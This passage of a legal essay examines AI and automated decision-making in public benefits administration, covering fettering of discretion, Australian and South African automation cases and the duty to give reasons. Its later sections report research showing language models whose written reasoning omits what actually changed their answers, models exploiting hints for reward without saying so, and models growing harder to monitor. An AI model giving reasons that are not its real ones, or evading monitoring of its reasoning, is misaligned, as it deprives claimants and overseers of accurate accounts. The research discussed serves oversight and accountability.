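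The Director may therefore adopt a savings limit of £1,000. An officer who reads about the hospital appointments and considers an exception may lawfully decide against it, but an officer who stops reading at the savings figure acts unlawfully. Ms Reed would struggle to prove which kind of officer she had, because both would send her the same letter. A fixed program is easier to challenge because its code determines whether it can make an exception.

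Fettering differs from unlawful delegation in that the official given the power still makes the decision, but treats an earlier, general choice as the answer instead of considering the case. The minister in *Lavender* did something close to both, because his fixed policy was to follow another minister's objection.

The faults also need different remedies. Parliament can fix a delegation problem by authorising the delegate, as it has for computers that make benefits decisions, but that authority does not by itself turn a discretionary power into a duty. If a statute let a computer exercise the Director's waiver power, Ms Reed could no longer complain that a machine had decided, but she could probably still complain that it had no means of considering her lost pay. Sales points out that someone may always present a relevant fact that the system was not trained to handle, and that the human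 decision-maker must not refuse to consider it.

### The case for consistency

Ms Reed wants an exception, but other claimants may care more about the agency treating them as it treated their neighbours. English courts have increasingly protected that interest.

*Mandalia v Home Secretary* (2015) concerned an Indian student who applied to stay in Britain. He had to show that he had held enough money for 28 consecutive days, but his bank statement covered only 22. An internal Home Office instruction required caseworkers to ask for missing documents in such cases, but they refused his application without asking. The UK Supreme Court held that he had a right to a decision that followed the instruction, even though he had not known about it.

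In *R (Lumba) v Home Secretary* (2011), the published policy favoured releasing foreign prisoners at the end of their sentences while the government arranged their deportation, but between 2006 and 2008 officials applied an unpublished policy of detaining nearly all of them. The Supreme Court held this unlawful. Sales (2025), in *The application of public law values and principles in automated governance*, quotes Lord Dyson's remark that the rule of law requires "a transparent statement by the executive" of how it will use broad powers.

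Courts have also objected when public bodies have too little policy. In *Bridges*, a 2020 case about live facial recognition, the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had left individual officers too much choice over whom to look for and where.

An agency therefore has good reason to write its policy down, publish it and follow it. Automation can help it do so, and Sales thinks courts should consider this benefit. But he also cites an older warning that an authority may not "pursue consistency at the expense of the merits of individual cases".

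Consistency also has no value when it means repeating an error. In a 2018 case about penalties for tobacco pricing, the Supreme Court declined to treat equal treatment as a separate ground of review. The competition authority had mistakenly given one company an assurance and later repaid its penalty, but it did not have to repeat the mistake for the other companies.

### Binding the future by contract or promise

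The second kind of fetter is a commitment to someone outside the authority. The trustees of Ayr harbour, in Scotland, had statutory powers to take land for harbour works, and they wanted some that belonged to a man named Oswald. To reduce his compensation, they offered a permanent commitment not to build on it in a way that would cut off the rest of his property from the harbour.

In *Ayr Harbour Trustees v Oswald* (1883), the House of Lords rejected the trustees' undertaking not to build on certain land. Parliament had given the trustees their powers for the public good, so they could not bind themselves and their successors never to use them. A later board might need to build on that land.

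Public bodies make binding contracts every day, so the rule cannot apply to every commitment. In *Birkdale District Electric Supply Co v Southport Corporation* (1926), an electricity company with statutory powers had agreed to charge no more than the neighbouring town did. The House of Lords upheld the agreement. Unlike the Ayr trustees, who had tried to give up part of a statutory power, the company had given up some freedom over prices but could still supply electricity, which was the purpose of its powers.

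Promises made outside contracts bind public authorities less strictly. A British government promised a public inquiry into the murder of Patrick Finucane, a Belfast solicitor, but a later government ordered a more limited review instead. In 2019 the Supreme Court held that ministers could depart from the promise because they had acted in good faith and on genuine policy grounds. Fairness may still require an authority to hear from the people who would lose out from such a change.

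### Dependence on one supplier

Suppose the agency buys a hardship model on a ten-year contract and closes its hardship team. After a few years, nobody at the agency knows how to decide a difficult waiver request. No leading case deals with this kind of dependence, but the older cases suggest how a court might approach it.

The terms of the contract would matter first. A clause promising that no official will ever overrule the model would resemble the undertaking at Ayr, because the agency would be giving up part of its power. A long contract period and a high exit fee would be more like the pricing agreement in *Birkdale*. They make it expensive to change course, but the Director can still waive a debt.

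The case is harder if the agency has promised nothing but has lost its staff. *Ayr Harbour* does not help, because there is no commitment for a court to strike down. *British Oxygen* might, because an agency is not willing to listen in any useful sense if nobody there can assess anything new Ms Reed says or change the result. A shortage of staff would be a poor excuse, as the dock board learned in *Barnard*.

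Dependence on a supplier is therefore mainly a fetter in practice, but it can produce unlawful decisions one at a time. Ms Reed might win a fresh decision. The court would be very unlikely to order the agency to rebuild its hardship team, and claimants who did not sue would be no better off. (Whether the agency could actually take the work back is a separate problem.)

The agency would have similar trouble with Lord Reid's other requirement. If a charity persuaded the Director that savings should count for less, only the supplier might be able to adjust the model, and it might be slow to do so or charge for it. Sales mentions the risk of "judgmental atrophy" among officials who work with algorithms. An agency whose officials are affected in this way may also stop noticing that its policy needs to change.

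### Australia's automatic cancellations

For more than two years, the software behind Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework did not account for a discretion that the statute provided. Since 2018, the framework has penalised people on income support who miss appointments or fail to look for work. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) describes how it works.

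A person can get a demerit for each missed obligation. Someone with five demerits can enter the "penalty zone", where they lose one week's payment for a first failure and two weeks' payment for a second. After a third failure, their payment is cancelled and they must wait four weeks and reapply. Even the usual payment leaves a single adult below a poverty line of A$978 a fortnight.

Under the original statute, an official who was satisfied that someone had persistently failed to meet their obligations and had no reasonable excuse "must" reduce or cancel the payment. In April 2022 Parliament made the penalty discretionary, so an official who found no reasonable excuse then had to consider whether to impose it at all. For example, someone might have no reasonable excuse for missing an appointment but have young children who would go without food if the payment were cancelled.

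The agencies did not update the computer system to reflect the new wording, so it kept cancelling payments automatically. People still had some part in the process, because officials were supposed to check for a reasonable excuse, but that was a different question from whether to cancel the payment.

The system unlawfully cancelled the payments of 964 people between April 2022 and July 2024. The head of the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) halted these cancellations on 4 July 2024. Another 45 people lost their payments automatically after that date under a separate section of the statute, and the department did not pause cancellations under that section until 24 September.

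The department had been slow to act. According to InnovationAus' *Compliance tech automated unlawful payment cancellations*, it had draft advice about the legal risk in March 2024. The Ombudsman thought the department should have stopped the cancellations at once, and concluded that it had apparently chosen to pass the risk to job seekers.

The Ombudsman also criticised how the change in the law came about. The department's policy staff had not properly consulted its operational staff or Services Australia, which delivers the payments. Neither agency's quality checks caught the error. The same 2022 legislation required the head of the department to establish a framework of digital protections, but more than three years later the framework did not exist.

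The department accepted all the recommendations, according to DEWR's *Secretary’s statement in response to the Ombudsman’s report* (2025). The Ombudsman released a second report in December 2025.

The effect was the same as a departmental policy of cancelling every time, but nobody had adopted such a policy. In *British Oxygen*, the ministry had chosen its £25 limit and could defend it. In the Australian case, Parliament had removed the word "must" from the statute, but the software still treated cancellation as mandatory. Huggins (2025) observes in *Regulating Automated Government Decision-Making* that the "if this then that" systems common in Australian agencies are suited only to decisions without discretion. This system suited the original statute, but it became unlawful because the statute changed and nobody checked the software against the new wording.

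### South Africa's distress grant

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant began in May 2020 as a payment of R350 a month to adults who had lost their livelihoods in the pandemic. It is now R370, about US$23. From April 2022 people could apply only online, and the social security agency relied on two automated checks, one against government databases and the other of applicants' bank accounts.

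In January 2025 Judge Leonard Twala of the High Court in Pretoria held both checks invalid. He found the databases unreliable because the government did not keep them up to date (*Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, Twala, 2025). A person could remain on the records of the unemployment insurance fund or the student aid scheme long after the payments had ended, and the agency would refuse the grant without finding out why the name was there.

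The bank check counted every deposit as income. An applicant failed if more than R624 arrived in a month, even if the money belonged to a relative who shared the account. The judge held that "income" meant money a person receives regularly from work or investments, so the system was rigidly applying the wrong test.

An unsuccessful applicant could appeal, but the regulations barred any evidence that had not been in the original application, so someone who wanted to explain a deposit could not. This was a plain refusal to listen to "something new", and the government conceded in court that the appeal was too narrow.

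Even so, Twala did not base the judgment on fettering. The judge found the checks unreasonable and unfair, and held that the government was using them for the ulterior purpose of excluding eligible people to save money. The judge also found that the bank check breached the constitutional rights to equality and social security. These grounds suited the case because the minister's regulations provided for the checks and barred new evidence. The rule against fettering restricts officials to whom the law gives a choice, so it is much less useful against a rigid rule that the law itself imposes.

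The British case *Johnson* (2020) had the same feature. The rules for Universal Credit, a benefit for people on low incomes, counted wages by the month in which they arrived. If a payday fell on a weekend, an employer might pay early, and two months' wages would then count against one month's benefit. Sales recounts that the government defended the rule partly by arguing that an automated system for millions of people needed simple inputs. The Court of Appeal held the rule irrational, although irrationality is usually much harder to prove than fettering.

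The South African government also had serious reasons for using the bank check. The scheme had millions of applicants and a real risk of fraud, and the National Treasury considered the check the most reliable evidence of income available. It thought a wider appeal could correct the mistakes. Judge Twala accepted that a scheme of this size needs safeguards but held that they must be fair. The judge also objected to leaving officials an "unfettered discretion" where the two checks conflicted.

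It is uncertain how many people the checks wrongly excluded. Approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million between March and April 2022, but the government had also lowered the income limit from R595 to R350, so the checks cannot explain the whole fall. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports the challengers' own figures of a 33% error rate in the databases and a 99% rejection rate for appeals. A rejection rate that high could be expected when appeals exclude new evidence.

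The judge ordered the government to allow applications in person and deleted the word "not" from the rule that applicants "may not" submit new evidence on appeal. Twala gave the government leave to appeal in March 2025. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026, when the Treasury warned that expanding the grant could cost up to R139 billion a year (Damons, 2026, *South Africa*). The court had still not ruled by 25 November (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*). About 8 million people receive the grant, and the government has postponed its planned replacement until the court rules.

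### Whether a language model can listen

A language model might have avoided some of these mistakes. It could have prompted a South African applicant to explain why R700 had arrived on the 14th, and interpreted the reply that the money was a cousin's wages. It could have read an Australian job seeker's letter about sleeping in a car. If the law requires only a willingness to consider something new, a model that reads every letter and can change the outcome may meet that requirement better than a tired officer with sixty files.

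Much depends on what the agency allows the model to do. If the agency instructs it to refuse everyone with savings above £1,000, the model is little better than a fixed program, even if it writes sympathetic letters. If the model can recognise an exceptional case but is not permitted to grant a waiver, the agency would need a person to receive such cases and act on them.

A model may also mention a fact without giving it any weight. Its letter to Ms Reed could express regret about her hospital appointments and then refuse her in the same words it would have used if she had never mentioned them. An agency could test for this by adding one serious new fact to each of 500 refused files and running them again. Some outcomes might change by chance, so the agency would also have to rerun the unaltered files. If 30 of the unaltered files change and 32 of the altered ones do, the new facts have made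 almost no difference.

A model could also make exceptions too easily. If it made one for any well-written plea, it would favor articulate people and those who used another model to write their letters. The agency would avoid fettering its discretion, but it would treat similar claimants differently.

A model also cannot decide to change the agency's policy. If Ms Reed argues that the savings limit is unfair to carers in general, her argument has to reach someone with the authority to change the limit. A model could help by collecting such arguments and reporting, for example, that 300 carers had made the same one. But if nobody read the report, the agency would be considering requests for exceptions while ignoring every argument against the rule itself.

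### One hundred caseworkers and one model

Suppose a model passes all these tests. A further objection concerns what happens when the same model decides every case.

Imagine one hundred officers decide 10,000 borderline requests a year to waive a debt, all from families with modest savings and some lost pay. Some officers give more weight to the savings and others to the lost pay, and together they waive half the debts. The agency replaces them with one model. It considers each family's letter and responds to unusual facts, but it gives savings slightly more weight than the average officer did. A slight difference can decide a borderline case, so the model might waive 1,500 debts instead of 5,000. No single refusal is unreasonable, and many of the old officers would have agreed with each one.

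The officers' differences had partly cancelled out. If a hundred officers' leanings were independent, their average would vary only a tenth as much as one officer's, because the spread of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of officers. A single model with a leaning as strong as a typical officer's has no others to offset it, so the agency's overall practice could be ten times as far from the middle. Real officers share managers and training, which makes the difference smaller. If their leanings had a correlation of 0.2, the agency's practice could be about twice as far from the middle.

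Ms Reed would also lose the chance to get a second opinion. She could once have asked another officer to look at her file, but a second run of the same model would have the same bias.

The best argument for calling this leaning an undisclosed policy starts from *Lumba*, where the Home Office followed an unpublished practice instead of its published policy. Claimants who do not know how heavily the model weighs savings cannot contest that weight, just as the prisoners in *Lumba* could not argue against a policy they had never seen. The agency could also find the leaning in an afternoon by running test files through the model, whereas testing a hundred officers would have been much harder. If the agency sees the result and keeps the model, it has chosen how to treat every claimant.

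On the other side, a policy is something a person adopts, and nobody at the agency adopted this. *British Oxygen* forbids decision-makers from refusing to listen, and the model does consider what applicants say. Nor have courts objected to a single human decision-maker having settled leanings. If the agency were small enough for the Director to decide every waiver, the Director's view of savings would affect every family, and lawyers would call that exercising the discretion. The old arrangement was also flawed, because the result for a borderline family depended on which officer opened the file.

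The comparison with the Director is the strongest argument against calling the model's leaning a policy. Its weakness is that the legislature chose the Director, who has to answer for their own views, whereas the model's leaning came from a supplier's training. This objection is about delegation, and it would remain even if the model responded perfectly to every argument put to it.

The more convincing view is that a model's leaning becomes a policy only when the agency learns of it and keeps using the model. Claimants would then have a strong argument under *Lumba* that the agency must publish the policy. The drawback is that an agency could avoid this duty by not checking its model for leanings.

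*Bridges* partly closes that gap. The Court of Appeal held that the police had breached their equality duty by failing to check whether their facial recognition software was biased. If most of the parents who lose pay to take children to hospital are women, the same duty would probably require the agency to look into a preference for savings over lost pay, even though that preference is not discriminatory on its face. If the preference affected men and women equally, only the lighter duty of inquiry from *Tameside* would apply.

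A Director who finds such a leaning could use several models that lean in different directions, but this would bring back the lottery. The Director would do better to decide how much savings should count, leave room for exceptions, and publish the decision so that Ms Reed knows what she has to argue against.

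## The duty to give reasons

The duty to give reasons requires a public body to explain its decisions well enough for people to understand and challenge them. Ms Reed, for example, can argue against a refusal only if she knows the reasons for it.

An official who has to write down the reasons may also find that the case for giving modest savings more weight than a fortnightly loss of pay doesn't hold up. Ms Reed can reply to a stated reason, perhaps by showing that the savings belong to her mother. A judge can compare the reason with the statute and quash a refusal that rests on something the Director had no right to consider. In a 1991 planning case, which the UK Supreme Court quoted in *Dover District Council v CPRE Kent* (2017), Lord Bridge compared the duty to give reasons to the principle that justice must be seen to be done.

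These benefits depend on the stated reason being the real one. If the agency cites Ms Reed's savings but refused her request for another reason, both her challenge and the judge's review will address the wrong issue.

### When English law requires reasons

As Sales explains, English law places no general duty on public bodies to give reasons. Statutes often impose one, and courts imply one where fairness requires it.

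In *Doody* (1994), prisoners serving mandatory life sentences challenged how the Home Secretary set the minimum period they had to serve before they could be considered for parole. According to the case notes in Oxford University Press's *Reasons*, the House of Lords held that he had to disclose "how his mind is working", including any reasons for departing from the period the judges had recommended. Otherwise a prisoner could not make an effective application for judicial review.

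Two other cases show how far the implied duty extends. In the first, the Civil Service Appeal Board did not explain why it had awarded an unfairly dismissed prison officer less than half of what an employment tribunal would have given him, and he had no right of appeal. The Court of Appeal required the Board to give reasons. In the second, a dental college challenged the research rating that affected its funding, and the court did not require reasons. Mr Justice Sedley distinguished decisions that always require reasons, because of their nature and impact, from those that require them only if something about the particular result triggers the duty. The college's rating was not strange enough to trigger it.

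If the statute didn't say whether reasons were required, a court could decide either way on whether the agency owed Ms Reed reasons for its refusal. The refusal affects her livelihood but not her liberty, so she might have to show that the result looked odd, which is hard to do without knowing the reasons. The agency would still take a risk by staying silent. In *Padfield* (1968), the House of Lords said that if all the apparent reasons favour one decision and a minister makes the opposite one without explanation, a court may infer that there was no good reason.

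*Dover* concerned a planning committee that had approved a controversial development against its own officers' advice. Cornerstone Barristers (2018) summarise the judgment as holding that the common law imposes no general duty to explain a grant of planning permission, but that fairness may require an explanation in some circumstances. The judgment also requires reasons to be intelligible and adequate, and to show what the authority concluded on the main disputed issues, though they can be brief and need not mention every consideration. The court asks whether the reasons leave genuine doubt about what the authority decided and why, and a claimant must show that any inadequacy caused real prejudice.

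In *Dover*, the UK Supreme Court thought it reasonable to infer that councillors who accept an officer's recommendation do so for the officer's reasons, unless something suggests otherwise. An agency would probably ask for the same inference when an official approves a refusal that an AI model drafted.

When a model drafts a refusal letter, the reasons in it are sometimes the official's own. If the official reads the draft, checks it against the file and agrees that the savings are decisive, the letter states the official's reason, whatever led the model to propose a refusal. If the official approves sixty drafts in a morning without reading them, nobody at the agency held the reasons in the letter, but a judge would see the same letter as in the first case.

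### The American, Canadian and European duties

American courts judge an agency's decision on the grounds the agency gave when it acted. The rule comes from the US Supreme Court's *Securities Comm'n v. Chenery Corp* (1943). A company's managers had bought shares during its reorganisation, and the Securities and Exchange Commission refused to let them benefit from those shares as other holders did. The Commission relied on principles about managers' duties that it believed courts had already established. The Court held that those principles did not support the Commission's order. Other findings might have justified the order, but the Commission had not made them, so the Court sent the case back.

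The US Supreme Court said that it was "not enforcing formal requirements". Its concern was that Congress had given the choice to the Commission, so a court that upheld the order on some better ground would have been making the choice itself. Stack (2007), in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery*, points out that this limit on courts is unusual. Courts regularly uphold statutes on grounds that Congress never stated, and appeal courts uphold judgments that lower courts reached for the wrong reasons.

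The rule is limited because an agency can reach the same result again for different reasons. The Commission did this after reconsidering the case, and the US Supreme Court upheld its decision in 1947.

*Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983) added the requirement that an agency examine the relevant data, explain a rational connection between the facts and its choice, and not ignore an important aspect of the problem. The federal road safety agency had dropped a rule that new cars must have airbags or automatic seatbelts. It expected most manufacturers to fit belts that people could detach, so it doubted that the rule would save many lives. The Supreme Court held the decision arbitrary because the agency had not considered requiring airbags alone.

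Canadian judges look even more closely at the reasoning. Alexander Vavilov was born in Toronto to Russian spies living under false names. The Registrar of Citizenship relied on a junior analyst's report to cancel his citizenship under an exception for the children of foreign governments' representatives and employees. In *Vavilov* (2019), the Supreme Court of Canada found the cancellation unreasonable because the analyst had not addressed strong indications that the exception covered only people with diplomatic privileges and immunities. The Court said that where the law requires reasons, the decision-maker's reasons must justify the decision, and it is not enough that the decision could be justified. A judge therefore starts from those reasons and looks for gaps in their logic.

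The European duty that bears most directly on AI comes from data-protection law. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The EU's Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her personal data to reach the result. A complex formula would not be enough because she could not understand it, though telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be. If the credit agency claimed the information was a trade secret, it had to disclose it to the court or the data-protection authority, which would weigh the competing interests.

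Under *State Farm* and *Vavilov*, courts review an agency's written reasons, and a language model can easily write a coherent letter that mentions every important fact. Reviewing the letter more strictly might therefore do little except favour agencies with better models. The European duty is more useful here because it concerns the procedure actually applied, but it is narrower, covering only automated decisions within the meaning of the GDPR.

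### Reasons that come too late

Sales describes the English courts as markedly resistant to post hoc rationalisations, which are justifications that someone makes up after a decision and that were not the reason for it. Even an honest official may reshape an explanation to answer a legal challenge. An authority that had to give reasons at the time of its decision therefore cannot ordinarily add to them or change them later, especially if no record from the time supports the new version.

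Courts have sometimes made an exception and considered an authority's later letters where it gave no reasons at first. They have also refused a remedy where adequate reasons arrived before the hearing, since ordering the authority to supply them again would achieve nothing. The UK Supreme Court took a stricter view in *Dover*. Earlier judges had treated a missing statement of reasons in an environmental case as a failure to publish information, which the council could put right afterwards, rather than as a breach of procedure. The Supreme Court found that distinction "artificial and unconvincing" and treated reasons as an intrinsic part of the procedure.

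An official can also give a false reason on time. *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) concerned a citizenship question that the US Commerce Secretary had added to the census. He said the Justice Department needed the data to protect voting rights, but the evidence showed that he had wanted the question from early on and had looked for a department to request it. The Supreme Court did not accept his stated reason. The challengers had seen far more of the government's internal papers than claimants usually do.

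Cases like that are rare, and courts mostly rely on when the reasons were recorded. An official who wrote down a reason in March cannot have invented it to answer a claim that arrived in June. Timing is much weaker evidence when the reasons come from a language model, because the model can produce the refusal and a full page of reasons in the same few seconds.

Sales suggests that courts could in principle be more open to reasons given after a decision when an automated system made it, because such systems often cannot give reasons immediately without losing speed. He adds that judges should examine these reasons carefully, especially if the responsible official cannot explain the system's result. The suggestion suits a statistical score, which comes with no explanation. A language model creates the opposite problem because it can easily produce reasons immediately, and their promptness is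 no evidence that they are the actual reasons for the decision. It could also give an agency that lost under *Chenery* a new rationale for the same refusal within hours.

### How a model's reasons can differ from its reasoning

A language model writes text one small piece at a time, calculating each piece from everything before it. If it states its decision before its reasons, the decision is already part of the text from which it calculates the reasons. After writing "refused", for example, it will give a plausible justification for refusing, whether or not the considerations it cites led to the refusal.

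Developers partly address this with reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. The answer then depends partly on that chain of thought. But the model also uses the rest of the file when it generates each word, and nothing forces it to mention every fact that influenced the answer. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it discloses what affected the answer.

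In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested whether a model's chain of thought mentions what influenced its answer, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave a model a multiple-choice question, then repeated the question with a hint pointing to one of the answers. If the model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably made the difference, so a faithful chain of thought would mention it. Young (2026) describes this design and repeats much of it in *Lie to Me*.

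The researchers used six kinds of hint. One cited an expert's opinion, and another claimed that the model had already chosen the answer. Others hid the answer in the question's metadata or in details of the grading system, or presented it as information from unauthorised access. The sixth relied on a visual pattern. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. A thorough explanation was not a sign of honesty, since explanations that left out the hint were on average longer than those that mentioned it.

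Rewarding models for correct answers made their reasoning somewhat more faithful, but the improvement soon levelled off. When training led models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. This matters for any agency that tunes a model to match its officials' past decisions, because that training rewards the right outcome without checking the explanation.

Young ran a similar test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the models' reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and larger models did not reliably score higher. The rate was lowest for hints that appealed to consistency with an earlier answer (35.5%) or to an expert's view (53.9%). Benefit files contain plenty of both, in the form of previous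 decisions and professional opinions.

The exact percentages deserve little weight. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test and 39% in Anthropic's, probably in part because Young's hints were more explicit and the standard for acknowledging them was broader. A second method of classifying the same 10,276 cases raised the overall figure from 69.7% to 82.6%. Both studies also used exam questions with planted wrong answers, which differ considerably from hardship requests. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models, a newer kind, were significantly better at disclosing such influences than models that do not reason in writing first.

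Another of Young's findings is more worrying for public bodies. Young used a rough keyword count to compare each model's working with the answer it then gave the user. The models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of their workings but only about 28.6% of their answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged it in 93% of its workings and none of its answers. This need not involve concealment, since a short answer naturally leaves things out. But Ms Reed receives only the letter, which is less reliable than the working.

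### Whether the working will stay readable

The models in those studies are older than the ones an agency can buy today, and recent evidence suggests that models' written reasoning is becoming less useful as a check.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined how well models can solve problems without writing down their reasoning and how far they can control the reasoning they do write. Both abilities make a model harder to monitor through its written reasoning. The researchers found that better basic language prediction and some changes in model design improved unwritten reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase control over written reasoning. They called their measures of both abilities imperfect, but concluded that models will become harder to monitor in this way as they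 become more capable.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models before release, reached a similar conclusion in December. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AISI, 2026) reports that several properties that make a system possible to monitor are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some have weakened faster than the institute expected. Visible reasoning is one of those properties, although overseers can also watch what a system does.

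Both organisations are mainly concerned with catching dangerous behaviour by AI agents, not with refusal letters. The legal problem is harder in one way. Incomplete reasoning may still be useful to a monitor looking for sabotage, because any sign of sabotage can be enough, but Ms Reed needs to know the particular consideration that decided her case.

The agency may not even have the model's original reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of the controls that AI vendors offer, reports that as of May 2026 OpenAI gave its customers summaries of a model's reasoning rather than the original. Anthropic's default varied by model, and for some models customers received no reasoning unless they changed the setting. A court that asked for the record made at the time might receive a model-written summary of the model's own account of its reasoning.

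O'Keefe and Winter (*Suspicious Minds*, 2026) argue that AI nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that developers should not sacrifice scrutiny for greater capability. Public authorities have some influence as customers. They could refuse to use a model for decisions that require reasons unless the supplier lets them keep a full record of the model's reasoning, though even a complete record would not show that this reasoning led to the decision.

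### An adequate letter with the wrong reason

Suppose that Ms Reed's agency uses a language model, with the legislature's authorisation, to decide hardship requests. She receives this explanation: "We have considered your wage, your savings of £2,300 and the pay you lose when your child attends hospital. Your savings exceed the debt of £1,840. We are satisfied that repayment at £20 a week would not cause hardship."

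The letter would probably satisfy an English court. It is short and clear, it deals with the main issue, and it leaves no obvious doubt about why she lost. It also mentions the hospital appointments, so the agency does not seem to have ignored anything important.

But Ms Reed's file also contains a note from six years ago, when the agency investigated her for fraud and cleared her. The model processed the note with the rest of the file. Nobody instructed it to count old investigations against people, but the supplier tuned it on past decisions in which requests with such notes had often failed. The note is irrelevant to hardship, so a refusal based on it is unlawful.

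Asking the model why it refused would not help much, since it would probably write another paragraph about savings. A more useful check is to change one fact and run the case again, repeating each version many times to allow for chance. The results might look like this:

| Version of the file | Refusals in 40 runs | Main reason in the refusal letters |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 37 | Savings exceed the debt |
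| Savings reduced to zero | 35 | Wage allows repayment by instalments |
| Hospital appointments removed | 38 | Savings exceed the debt |
| Investigation note removed | 11 | Savings exceed the debt |

If Ms Reed's savings were the real reason for the refusals, removing them should have helped her a great deal, but refusals fell only from 37 to 35, which could easily be chance. The letters then gave a different reason for the same result. Removing the hospital appointments made no real difference either, so the letter's assurance that the agency had "considered" them was empty. Only removing the note, which no letter had mentioned, changed the outcome.

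This applies the method of the hint experiments to a benefit file. It also shows how *Chenery* could fail. An American court would review only the reason the agency gave, find that savings were a proper consideration, and uphold the refusal even though savings had little to do with it.

The test is limited because the tester has to think of removing the note, and a real file may contain 200 separate items. Testing each one 40 times would take 8,000 runs. If a single item is responsible, the tester can find it faster by removing half of the file to see which half contains it, then splitting that half, and so on, for about eight rounds. This shortcut fails if two items are each enough for a refusal. If the savings and the note had each been sufficient, removing only one would have changed nothing, and the tester would have needed to remove both.

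Some facts are also hard to change without changing others. If the tester deletes the child's illness but leaves the lost pay, the file describes a parent who misses work every fortnight for no apparent reason, which may itself affect the result. The tester needs the same version of the model too, which the supplier may have withdrawn. A rerun can show that a fact affected the result, but a lawyer still has to decide whether the law allowed it to.

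Ms Reed could not run the test herself. She could ask a judge to order disclosure, but Sales explains that English courts usually refuse requests meant to contradict an authority's evidence unless something already suggests that the evidence is inaccurate. She has only the letter, which seems sensible and so gives her no grounds for the request. The agency's duty of candour might not help either, because its officials may sincerely believe the explanation in the letter.

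If the case went further, the court would probably need an expert. Sales expects judges to admit more expert evidence about automated systems, and perhaps to hear experts cross-examined. Judges may also have to restrict who can see a supplier's code. He warns that this will be slow and expensive, and few people would go through it over £1,840.

The agency is much better placed to run the test. It could take a random sample of refusals each month, remove the stated reason from each file, and count how often the claim is still refused. Some claims should still be refused, because a claimant may have failed for two good reasons. But if most are still refused and the letters merely switch to another reason, the agency should stop sending those letters. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* gives European agencies an added incentive to have such tests ready, because an agency that wants to explain a decision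 by telling people which different facts would have changed it must first find out which facts those are.

### Records in place of explanations

Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) argue in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* that the search for better explanations is too narrow, because an automated decision is the product of a long process involving people as well as software, and faults often arise outside the model. The process begins when somebody commissions the system and continues through the choice of training data, design, testing, individual decisions, their effects and any later investigation. They propose keeping suitable records at each stage so that an outsider can examine the whole process, an approach they call reviewability.

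They took the idea from English administrative law, in which judges already look at how an authority reached a decision as well as at the decision itself. It also addresses a problem they call unwitting opacity. People who build and run a system may fail to record why they made a choice because it never occurs to them that anyone will ask.

The automatic cancellations in Australia support this argument. An explanation of any one cancellation could have described the person's missed obligations accurately, but only somebody who compared the software's specification with the amended statute could have found the fault.

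Records would also help in Ms Reed's case. A commissioning file might show that somebody connected the investigation database to the model because connecting everything was easier. The supplier's documents might show that the supplier tuned the model on past refusals. A log of the exact file the model received, the model's version and its settings would let somebody rerun the case. Sales lists good audit trails as a possible benefit of automation, since programmers can design a system to keep them.

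Cobbe and colleagues want agencies' records to suit the people who will use them, so an auditor and a judge may need different ones. They do not want agencies to record everything, because indiscriminate logging would threaten privacy and an investigator can miss the important page among a hundred thousand others. Partial records can also mislead, by making a fault seem to lie in whichever part of the process they cover.

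They also object to making claimants responsible for understanding the model used to judge them, since people often have no choice about being subject to it. This is a fair criticism of explanations full of technical detail. But the records they propose may not be meant for the claimant, and Ms Reed cannot reply to a commissioning file that she never sees. An auditor might discover the problem with the old notes two years later, after she had repaid the debt. Keeping records is therefore a poor substitute for telling her why she lost, though it is much more useful for checking whether what the agency told her was true.

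Records alone would not settle that question either, because they would prove only that the model received the investigation note along with 199 other items. Somebody would still have to run the case again to find out whether the note changed the decision.

### People rationalise too

Defenders of automation can reply that the law sets a higher standard for machines than for people. Human officials also give reasons that did not produce their decisions, often without knowing it.

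Psychologists have demonstrated this many times. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which researchers asked shoppers to choose the best of several identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to choose the pair furthest to the right, but when asked why, nobody mentioned its position. An officer who refuses Ms Reed because her letter sounded entitled may honestly believe that the savings were the reason.

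Courts have long accepted official reasons without being able to verify that they were the real ones. When the House of Lords asked the Home Secretary to show how he had reasoned, it could not check whether his account was accurate. Judges accept written reasons partly because questioning every official about their motives would be intolerable. If an agency's model misstates its reasons in 30% of cases, nobody can confidently say that the hardship team misstated its reasons less often.

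The reply is a strong answer to anyone who would ban AI because its explanations are imperfect, but it does not show that agencies can treat a model's reasons as they treat an official's. An official who must explain a refusal to Ms Reed can change their mind while writing, but a model that writes the letter after deciding the case cannot change the decision unless the agency lets it. An official can occasionally be cross-examined in court, and a manager can discipline one who lies. A single model that counts past investigations against people will also do so in every file that contains one.

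An agency can also find out far more about a model's real reasons than anyone could about an official's, provided that it has kept the case file and the version of the model that decided the case. In a few minutes, it can have the model decide the same prisoner's case forty times, with one fact changed and no memory of the earlier attempts, which no judge could have the Home Secretary do.

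## What an institution must keep when AI decides

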